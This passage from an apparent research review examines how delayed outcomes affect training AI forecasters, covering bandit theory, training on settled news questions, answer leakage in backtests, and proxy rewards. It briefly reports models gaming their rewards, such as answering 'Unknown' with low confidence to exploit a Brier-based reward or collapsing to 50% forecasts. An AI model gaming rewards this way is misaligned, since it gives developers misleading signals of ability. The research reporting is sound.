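Drug use and political alliances change mostly gradually and without regard to anybody's forecasts, so illnesses and elections are neither independent draws from a fixed distribution nor the moves of an opponent. Share prices are closer to the adversarial case, since traders who notice a pattern may trade it away. Wan, Yao and Song (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, analyse the case where the best answer moves by a limited amount. Their upper bound on regret is proportional to √(d̄T(P + 1)), where d̄ is the average delay and P is how far the best answer moves in total. A longer delay therefore raises the bound most when the best answer moves furthest.

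In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on a stream of images. They tested it on each new batch and gave it the correct labels some number of batches later. On a collection of 39 million photographs sorted by location, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. At 128 photographs per batch, the delay withheld only 12,800 labels at any time. The number of known outcomes was therefore almost the same in both cases, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy.

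Botos and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the images over time. With a ten-batch delay, the drop was 7.9 percentage points on photographs of landmarks but 2.8 on satellite images, which changed more slowly. Part of the drop may also occur because similar images tend to come in bursts. A network with immediate labels can then score well by repeating recent answers, which it can't do when labels are delayed.

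Extra computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Training on older labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones worked better. With a 100-batch delay, this recovered 87% of the lost accuracy on landmarks, 16% on the location photographs and none on a set of yearbook portraits. This suggests that older cases can replace recent ones only if some of them resemble current cases.

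Joulani and colleagues also assume that the time a result takes does not depend on what the result is. Questions like the one about OpenAI's filing violate this assumption, and *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) shows that the results seen so far can then be biased. Suppose 30% of the 500 daily questions will end in yes, at times spread evenly over the year, while every no takes the full year. After two years, the system would have all 182,500 answers from the first year but only 27,375 from the second, and those from the second would all be yes. The share of yes answers so far would be 39%. Developers can correct this by ignoring any question less than a year old, but then they lose the most recent evidence.

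The theory assumes a program that starts with no known outcomes, but a real forecasting system can start with questions that have already been resolved, so it doesn't have to go through a first year without outcomes to learn from.

### How many revisions are enough

If the world is stable, a learner may need very few revisions. Clinical trials run in batches, with each group of patients treated before doctors know the results for the next group's design. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how much is lost when a doctor choosing between two treatments can look at the results only after each of M batches. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible regret over T patients grows as

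T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

One batch gives T, which means no learning at all. Two give T^(2/3), three give T^(4/7), and the exponent quickly approaches 1/2, its value when doctors can check the results after every patient. For 1,825,000 patients, ignoring constants, the figures are about 14,900 for two batches, 3,800 for three and 2,200 for four, compared with 1,350 when doctors can check after every patient. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to any fixed number of treatments.

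By this standard, ten revisions in ten years would be almost as good as 3,600. But AI development differs from the doctor's problem in two ways. First, the best designs begin with a small batch, so few patients get the worse treatment before the first results, whereas a system that answers 500 questions a day has answered 182,500 before its first result. Second, the doctor chooses between existing treatments, while AI developers often think of the next method only after seeing how the last one failed, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of progress.

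### Finding the step that mattered

A late result may be hard to learn from because many steps came before it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to a 1961 paper by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. They measure delay by the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, and give two reasons for delay. Sometimes success requires further actions, as when a player has to pick up a key long before reaching the door it opens. In other cases the action has already decided the outcome, but the learner finds out later. The learner then has to ignore everything that happened in between, which is hard because many learning methods give more credit to recent actions.

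A forecast about next year's election belongs mostly to the second group. The forecaster gives one probability, and nothing they do afterwards affects whether it was right. The reasoning behind the forecast may have many steps, as a mathematical proof can, but waiting a year for the result doesn't add any. A portfolio is harder, because its five-year return reflects hundreds of decisions that depend on one another.

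Credit assignment can also be hard when results come quickly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the problem for language models that use tools over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one software repair set-up, a model took about 64 turns on average before it received a score, though such a task may take only minutes or hours. If a simple training method penalizes every turn equally for a failure, a wrong move on turn three counts no more than each of the dozens of correct moves after it.

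Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from final results needs more data than learning from a score for every step, but only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reduces that factor to the number of steps itself. If that applied to a portfolio with 60 monthly decisions, learning from five-year returns alone would take roughly 60 times as many portfolios as learning from a reliable score for each decision.

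Both results require past records that adequately cover the situations and actions a new strategy would involve. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) deals with processes in which this coverage worsens exponentially with each added step. In these processes, final results alone become insufficient beyond a certain number of steps.

### Which tasks can separate the explanations

Waiting time and the number of settled cases can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

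| | Many settled cases | Few settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Short wait** | Code that automatic tests can check | The winner of a US presidential election, forecast the night before |
| **Long wait** | Ten-year risk of heart disease | Five-year results of large US share funds |

Code and share funds provide little evidence about the effect of delay. Every explanation predicts fast progress on short pieces of code, and slow progress on five-year fund results could be due to either the long wait or the small number of known outcomes.

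Presidential elections would be a more informative test if there were enough of them to measure AI progress. The press covers them heavily and a forecast takes an expert days at most, so AI should keep pace under both the text version and the task-horizon explanation. Under the outcomes version, AI should lag because there are so few elections to learn from. But if it takes 96 years of elections to reliably distinguish a good forecaster from a coin flip, researchers can't tell whether this year's model is better than last year's.

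The remaining tasks are those like heart disease, where only the strict reading predicts that AI will lag. If it does, the cause could be old data or too few revisions of the method. Researchers could test whether old data causes a lag by taking a task with quick results and withholding the latest year of answers from the model. Developers could still revise the method every day.

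## Training on events already settled

Nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known, but a language model can practise forecasting past events if it hasn't already learned how they turned out. If this works, late results need not slow training, which is what the lenient reading of Wei's argument implies.

### Turning old news into practice

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model in this way. Their procedure has six steps:

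1. Choose a past date and freeze a collection of news articles there, leaving out everything published later.
2. Use the frozen articles to write a yes-or-no question about an event whose outcome will become clear after that date.
3. Have a second language model read later news and record what happened. Discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
4. Give the model in training the question and the earlier articles, and have it reason its way to a probability. Do this four times. The answers usually differ, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
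5. Score each of the four forecasts against the recorded outcome.
6. Adjust the model so that the reasoning behind the better forecasts becomes more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

The events originally took between a few days and several weeks to settle. The reward for a forecast p is

y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This *log score* is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but higher is better and confident mistakes cost far more. A forecast of 0.999 for an event that doesn't happen earns −6.9. Turtel and colleagues keep all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, because a forecast of exactly 1 that turned out wrong would carry an infinite penalty.

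A raw reward depends heavily on how hard the question was. Training therefore uses the *group-relative advantage*, which is a forecast's reward minus the average reward of all K forecasts on the same question:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K.

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the model's four forecasts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Forecast | Reward if rates fall | Advantage if rates fall | Reward if they don't | Advantage if they don't | Average advantage if the true chance is 70% |
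|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.44 | −2.30 | −1.11 | −0.03 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.19 | −1.20 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | +0.03 | −0.92 | +0.28 | +0.11 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.66 | −0.36 | +0.84 | −0.21 |

If the bank cuts rates, training most favours the reasoning behind the 0.9 forecast, even if 0.7 was the best forecast anyone could have made from the evidence. Training on a single question can therefore make the model's forecasts worse. Over many questions with a true chance of 70%, the effects average out to those in the last column, where 0.7 gains the most and 0.9 loses slightly.

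The usual version of this method, *group relative policy optimization*, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can change which forecast the training favours. In the example, the rewards are more spread out if rates don't fall (a standard deviation of 0.71) than if they do (0.41), so dividing gives a "no" less weight relative to a "yes". By their formula, which holds for large groups, a model whose forecasts were always spread like these four would move towards 0.80 when the true chance was 0.70. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was the right one. Turtel and colleagues, too, leave out the division.

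### What the trained models gained

In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues had already trained a model on settled questions. They had it produce several forecasts with reasoning for each question, used the outcomes to pick the best ones, and trained it to imitate them. With reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its poor forecasts and keeps producing new forecasts to learn from as it changes. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), some of the *Future-as-Label* researchers applied this method to a model with 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That model matched or beat OpenAI's much stronger o1 on questions from a prediction market.

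For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it only on questions from later dates. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, training lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model gave 0.239, so smoothing out random variation can't explain the gain.

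The starting point was very weak, since always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. If 30% of the test questions resolved yes, which is Metaculus's long-run rate, always answering 0.3 would have scored 0.21, about the same as the larger model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes can encourage this in some set-ups. The researchers who ran the training work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in this kind of training, although they have published the questions and the trained model for others to check.

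The forecasting company Mantic describes a similar gain in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b learned to forecast by training on about 10,000 questions, with background material collected by search agents. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous quarter, scores 22.3.

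Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some of them came from months after the test. Background material for a question from autumn 2025 could easily mention what had happened that spring. The test questions were not in the training set, but part of the gain may come from what the model had read about later events.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted far more questions than forecasting platforms can supply. They rejected live events as "too slow as a feedback loop for training" and used a program to write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Of its 745,000 drafts, 52,000 passed quality checks. Most ask for a name or a place, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Bad reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time but rarely produces the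 right name, so open-ended questions reduce the noise that makes forecasting a poor fit for Wei's conditions.

When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model using only a version of the Brier score, it learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess with low confidence brought very little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. On a test set of 302 questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is 15 times as large.

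### Many questions or much practice

In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained another small model on different amounts of data, and its forecasts kept improving as the number of questions grew. That fits the outcomes version of the data-abundance explanation. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, got a large improvement from just 1,028 events. They trained the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive, read what it found and forecast each event from several different dates before it was settled. On 230 later events its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. (These scores cover questions with several options and run from 0 to 2, so they look worse than scores on yes-or-no questions. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771.)

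Asking about each event on several dates produced 3,965 training tasks from the 1,028 events. When Ye and colleagues used only one date per event, with the same number of forecasts and updates at each step, the score was 0.668, worse than the 0.626 with several dates. Developers can therefore improve a model more with the same events by reusing them, which is evidence against the outcomes version. The evidence is weak because GLM-4.5-Air had already learned from an enormous amount of text. The 1,028 events refined an existing skill and may not have been enough to create one.

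Using several dates improved forecasts by 0.017 when they were made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 when they were made more than two weeks ahead. If a longer wait itself made events harder to learn from, the earlier forecasts should probably have improved less. But early forecasts leave more room for improvement, and the waits were still short compared with a year.

To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and original models the same articles, so that neither could gain from better searching. The trained model's Brier score was still about 0.06 better. With no articles, it was 0.035 better, so more than half of the 0.06 advantage came from a general improvement in turning questions into probabilities. Better searching added less, as articles that the trained model had found improved the scores of four different models by between 0.011 and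 0.016.

### Learning from tomorrow's results

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening at 20:00, the system selects 500 questions from about 2,000 candidates, all expected to settle the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and probabilities. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the results, gives each stored forecast a reward (its negative Brier score) and updates the model.

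Han and colleagues ran this cycle for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each original model and its eight daily versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day for all three models, though the paper shows these gains only in plots. All three also improved in a separate test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and on some days a trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

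The models could visit prediction markets while searching, so they may partly have learned to look up what other people expected, which is useful but is a different skill from forecasting.

Even after a one-day wait, the system couldn't find answers to 36% of the questions at the scheduled time over five days of observation, and it discarded them. At that rate, the eight days produced about 2,600 scored questions. Han and colleagues say that discarding questions wastes useful feedback, and they leave longer delays to future work.

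The choice of next-day questions lends considerable support to the feedback-loop explanation. If the questions had taken 90 days to resolve, an eight-day experiment would have produced no updates. In a longer experiment, every reward would apply to forecasts made by a three-month-old version of the model. Some developers instead reward a model's research process before the outcome is known, but that reward may not match how good the forecast was.

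Only live training has to wait for outcomes. A developer who uses the archive gets the same kind of reward immediately, so *FutureWorld* supports the strict reading for new events but not for old ones. The outcomes of live questions can't be in the model's training text, but questions settled within a day can be narrow. One example from the paper is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. Predicting that gives little practice for judging an election a year away.

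### How the knowledge cutoff shrinks the archive

A model can learn forecasting from past events only if their outcomes came after its knowledge cutoff. Developers can reuse old examples indefinitely for most tasks, but Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as newer models come into use. The questions in *Future-as-Label* were about 2024 and early 2025, so they would be useless for a model whose training text runs into 2026.

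The limit is much tighter for questions that take a long time to resolve. Suppose a model's training text ended 12 months ago and new questions appear at a steady rate. Developers can use only questions that somebody could have asked after the cutoff and whose answers are known today.

| Time until the question settles | Share of the year's questions that developers can use |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 98% |
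| 3 months | 75% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 11 months | 8% |
| More than 12 months | None |

Using questions asked before a model's training data ends doesn't lengthen the forecast it has to make. If a question was asked two years ago and settled last month, training data that ends a year ago would exclude the answer but include the first year's news, so the model would in effect be forecasting less than 12 months ahead.

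Training a language model to forecast ten years ahead would therefore require a model whose training text ended at least ten years ago, and no capable model is that old. Researchers have built models whose knowledge stops at a particular year, but *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) reports that these are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones.

The lenient reading therefore favors slow tasks less than it first appears to. Long waits reduce the number of cases that a new language model can use, even when the archive contains plenty. For each new model, a program like Chandak and colleagues' can write thousands of new questions that resolve in weeks, but questions that take a year or more are scarce. This shortage doesn't affect formulas like PREVENT, which researchers fit from scratch to patient records and which contain no information from the news.

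### How answers leak into backtests

*Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model that shouldn't have it. It can make a model look much better in a backtest than it would be at real forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of several kinds.

Sometimes the choice of question gives away the answer. In 2021, people could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who put that question to a model in 2025 would have had to know the answer already, and because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, it could only be no. Other questions, like the one about OpenAI's filing, can settle early only as a yes, so including them reveals that the answer is yes. For example, the dataset from Halawi and colleagues, which covered questions that settled between June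 2023 and January 2024, asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had this flaw.

Questions that a program writes from later news have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even simple programs could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Turtel and colleagues reduce this risk by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues write theirs from articles that report the outcome, and over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer. Such leakage can inflate test scores, and it can also harm training. A model trained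 on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

Web searches also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020. One result was misdated and described later events. Another explained how the US Electoral College works, which had little to do with that date until the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may be old, but a search engine trained on later data can still rank first the ones that later became important.

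Published cutoff dates are also unreliable. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and gave no sign of knowing about later events until Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023. It then correctly said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met on November 15. This isn't conclusive, because October newspapers had already discussed a visit and the model could have guessed the date.

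The same doubt applies to *Future-as-Label*. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events happened after Qwen3-32B's cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff and came out in April 2025. Qwen3-32B's original training text could therefore include some of the events. Leakage is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because a model that had memorized many of the answers would probably have scored better than 0.247 before training on these events. But that training could still have taught the model to make better use of partly memorized information.

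Training creates another kind of leakage. If a model learns who won an election and then practises on a question about the primaries, it has a strong hint. Asking the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows about recent events and practises only short forecasts. The effect may be small in practice, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

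### How much leakage inflates scores

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information. At least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer directly for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. When gpt-oss-120b made forecasts from pages with leaked information, its Brier score was 0.10, compared with 0.24 from clean pages. This 0.14 difference is twice the improvement that Turtel and colleagues achieved by training.

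Leakage through a model's memory is harder to measure. Researchers often compare a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, and suspect leakage if it does better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training text, but the check still indicated leakage in four of the five models. Training text is more relevant to events soon after the cutoff than to later ones, so the earlier questions are easier even without leakage.

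Even a partial memory can have a large effect. Let b be the Brier score that a model would have earned on a question without leakage, and w the fraction of the way that leaked information moves its forecast towards the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times as large as before, and squaring it gives (1 − w)²b. The score therefore improves by

b − (1 − w)²b = b · w(2 − w).

A forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36, the square of its error. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 0.7 and the score falls to 0.09. This shift gives the model 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. Because the error is squared, leakage matters most on questions the model would otherwise get badly wrong.

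Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on invented news articles about 988 real questions. The articles were the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's stated the outcomes. With one article per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 articles it was 0.063 better. With 64 articles, the difference was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

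Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models, in GPT-5.5. They compared its answers to past questions with forecasts that related models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's lead over those forecasts was 0.078 larger on questions that settled just before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that settled just after. They found no significant leakage in the other models they tested, but most of those tests could have missed an effect as large as the one from 64 articles.

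### Keeping the answers out

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three models a set of economic figures and asked them to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth without using anything they knew from after a certain date. They then repeated the request with the same figures but a supposed current date long after the models' release. A model that followed the instruction would have given similar forecasts both times. All three gave different ones, which suggests they were using what they remembered about the real dates.

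Filtering out leaked answers helps but is not enough by itself. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that limits searches by date, uses a language model to look for leaks in the results, restricts the dates that other tools can return, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. Paleka and colleagues warn that removing leaky pages can itself distort a test. A page that now shows the correct outcome may originally have pointed to the wrong one, and deleting it then removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster who didn't know the outcome.

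Checking a model's reasoning after it has searched is more effective. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into separate claims and estimated how much each claim contributed to the forecast. With date-filtered search, facts from after the forecast date accounted for 5% to 13% of the total contribution, depending on the model. This fell to 1% to 2% when a second program checked the date of every claim and allowed only those that passed into the final forecast. The average Brier score worsened by at most 0.015. The check can't catch a memory that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

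Two precautions prevent most leakage. The first is to search a saved copy of the news, such as the monthly snapshots from the Common Crawl web archive, instead of using a live search engine. The second is to treat a model's release date as its cutoff, because nothing that happened later can be in its original training text. Ye and colleagues did both, so their results are more trustworthy than those of *Future-as-Label* or Mantic. However, using the release date excludes the months between a model's real cutoff and its release, which removes some of the longest questions in the archive.

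Live testing is safer still, and Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard, but it brings back the wait. If developers found a promising way to train models for one-year forecasts, a live test would take a year to show whether it worked, and by then they would probably be using a different model.

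## Early substitutes for late outcomes

A developer who can't wait a year for an outcome can look for an earlier sign of whether a forecast was good, and train on that. If AI improves at a task despite late results, supporters of the feedback-loop explanation can say that somebody found such a sign. The strength of this defence depends on how closely such signs track the outcomes they replace.

### Correcting one forecast with the next

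*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%. The usual way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather. *Temporal-difference learning* instead compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's. Because the forecast rose, the learner raises its forecasts for future days that look like Monday.

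Suppose the program moves a forecast a tenth of the way towards whatever it is compared with.

| Monday's 50% is compared with | New forecast for days like Monday |
|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast of 75% | 52.5% |
| Saturday's weather, if it rains | 55% |
| Saturday's weather, if it stays dry | 45% |

If Tuesday's forecast is right, three in four such Saturdays will be wet, and waiting for them gives an average of 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45% = 52.5%. The temporal-difference method gives the same average four days sooner, and with less noise because it doesn't depend on a single Saturday's weather. If Tuesday's forecast is wrong and the true chance is still 50%, waiting would leave Monday's forecast unchanged on average, while the temporal-difference method would wrongly raise it, introducing a bias.

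The methods are related because the error of a forecast equals the sum of all later changes. If Pₜ is the forecast on day t, Pₘ the last forecast and z the outcome (1 or 0), then

z − Pₜ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − Pₘ).

A program can apply these changes one day at a time. Sutton's method weights them using a setting, λ, between 0 and 1. It adjusts Monday's forecast using the full change from Monday to Tuesday, λ times the next day's change, λ² times the one after, and so on. With λ = 1, a simple linear program learns exactly what it would have learned by waiting until Saturday. With λ = 0, it adjusts each day's forecast using only the next day's.

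Sutton tested this with a marker that starts in the middle of a row of seven positions and steps left or right at random until it reaches an end. Programs had to estimate the chance of finishing at the right end from each position. After one pass through ten walks, programs that learned only from the outcomes made the worst estimates, and those with a λ of about 0.3 made the best.

Temporal-difference learning can also mislead. Suppose a player knows that a certain position in a game leads to defeat 90% of the time. A new position leads to that one, and the player happens to win. The method rates the new position as bad, which is correct if the win was luck. But if games that reach the bad position through the new one always end in a win, the method wrongly rates a winning position as bad, at least at first.

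Temporal-difference learning lets a program use new cases before their outcomes are known, by correcting earlier predictions with later ones. It still needs some cases with known outcomes, because the later predictions must be reasonably accurate to be useful as corrections. For example, a second-year estimate of a patient's ten-year risk can improve on the first-year estimate only if the program has learned to make accurate second-year estimates from patients whose ten-year outcomes are known.

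Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*. Their system, Milkyway, forecasts the same open question on several days, compares the attempts and writes guidance for the next one. The model doesn't change. One question was about a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei, which turned out to be 4.48. Milkyway first answered 35.2 because it had used the wrong statistic. After comparing its attempts, it recorded which source to consult, and its last forecast was 5.24. Versions without this guidance ended at about 27.

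In four comparisons, Milkyway's score rose by 13 to 17 points between four days and one day before the answer was due, compared with 1 to 8 points for repeated forecasting without memory. Each comparison used only 28 to 35 questions, and the guidance applied to one question at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that the system became better at forecasting in general.

### Market prices as interim labels

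A prediction market supplies a new forecast whenever somebody trades. A developer can treat today's price as the answer a model should have given, even for an election two years away. This also avoids the problem of the shrinking archive of questions with known outcomes, because unresolved questions have prices too.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first tested how much the noise in outcomes matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy scored one copy of a small model against the correct answers. A second copy saw only a random yes or no, as it would with a real event. The correct answer set the chance of a "yes", so an answer of 70 produced a "yes" 70% of the time. A third copy received rewards only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 examples, the first copy got about 75% of the problems right,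 the second about 65% and the third about 67%, so with this few examples, training on random outcomes worked no better than rewarding the format alone.

Levy then trained small models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up matching market prices more closely than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the test measured agreement with prices, so it doesn't show that the model predicted events better. When Levy trained models on actual outcomes, they learned to answer 50% to everything. In a note added in 2026, Levy says this result is weaker than it looked, because the training method divided rewards by their standard deviation, a step that Turtel and colleagues leave out. Turtel and colleagues' model and others have since learned from outcomes successfully.

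Training on market prices instead of outcomes reduces noise, but a model that copies prices also copies their errors. Suppose a market gives a 65% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. A model trained on the price will stay 5 percentage points off however long it trains. A model that estimates the rate from n outcomes has a typical error of √(0.21/n), which falls to 5 points when n is 84. The price is therefore the better guide until 84 such events have resolved. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends training on both prices and outcomes, since a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market.

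### Probabilities that contradict each other

A forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election has made an error that can be detected before the election. A *consistency check* asks a forecaster several related questions and tests whether the answers follow the laws of probability. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used these checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with questions that would not resolve for years. For example, they asked each question alongside its opposite, or reworded it and checked whether the forecast changed.

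Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured whether violations predict poor forecasts. They imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster, and they measure inconsistency by the profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, that profit is

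−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

It is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing the check.

The study tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's consistency violations and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to make worse forecasts.

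| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B if A happens, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both A and B fits the chances of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A or B fits the chances of each | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best rule was a strong predictor, but others were useless or misleading on the news questions. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are better at both tasks. Still, the error rate on a general-knowledge exam correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the best rule measured something more specific than general ability.

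Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by having it answer related questions and adjusting its answers to reduce contradictions. The adjusted forecasts broke the chosen consistency rules less often, but they didn't reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. This is a serious problem for training on consistency, because a model that answers 50% to every question is consistent about each event and its opposite, even though its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

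### Agreement with other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle soon, or ever. Organisers divide forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest estimate.

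Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may also settle on an answer that took no research. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all spend days on the problem and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without any work. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues argue that the lazy solution is ruled out if the others know that one participant is conscientious and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

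In their experiment, 1,284 people in early June 2021 forecast ten quantities for June 30, including Covid cases, oil prices and temperatures. The researchers told one group, under ordinary scoring, that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for the same prize by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the median person's error was below the third group's average by 0.53 standard deviations with ordinary scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 with no incentive. On a second measure, which covered the whole range that people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than ordinary scoring.

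The experiment shows that scoring people on agreement can motivate them about as well as scoring them on accuracy, at least for questions a few weeks ahead. It doesn't show that people or models can learn from such scores, because the participants completed only one survey. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method for long-range scenarios, where its accuracy is hardest to test. Many language models have learned from much the same text and may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who researched a question independently.

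### Rewards for good reasoning

A judge can also score how a forecaster reached an answer. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, used such scores to train a 35-billion-parameter model. The model researches a question in stages and summarises its evidence and current probability after each one. A second language model, which is not given the outcome, grades each stage on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward is the average grade, between 0 and 1, but drops to −1 if the model invents a fact or makes another serious error.

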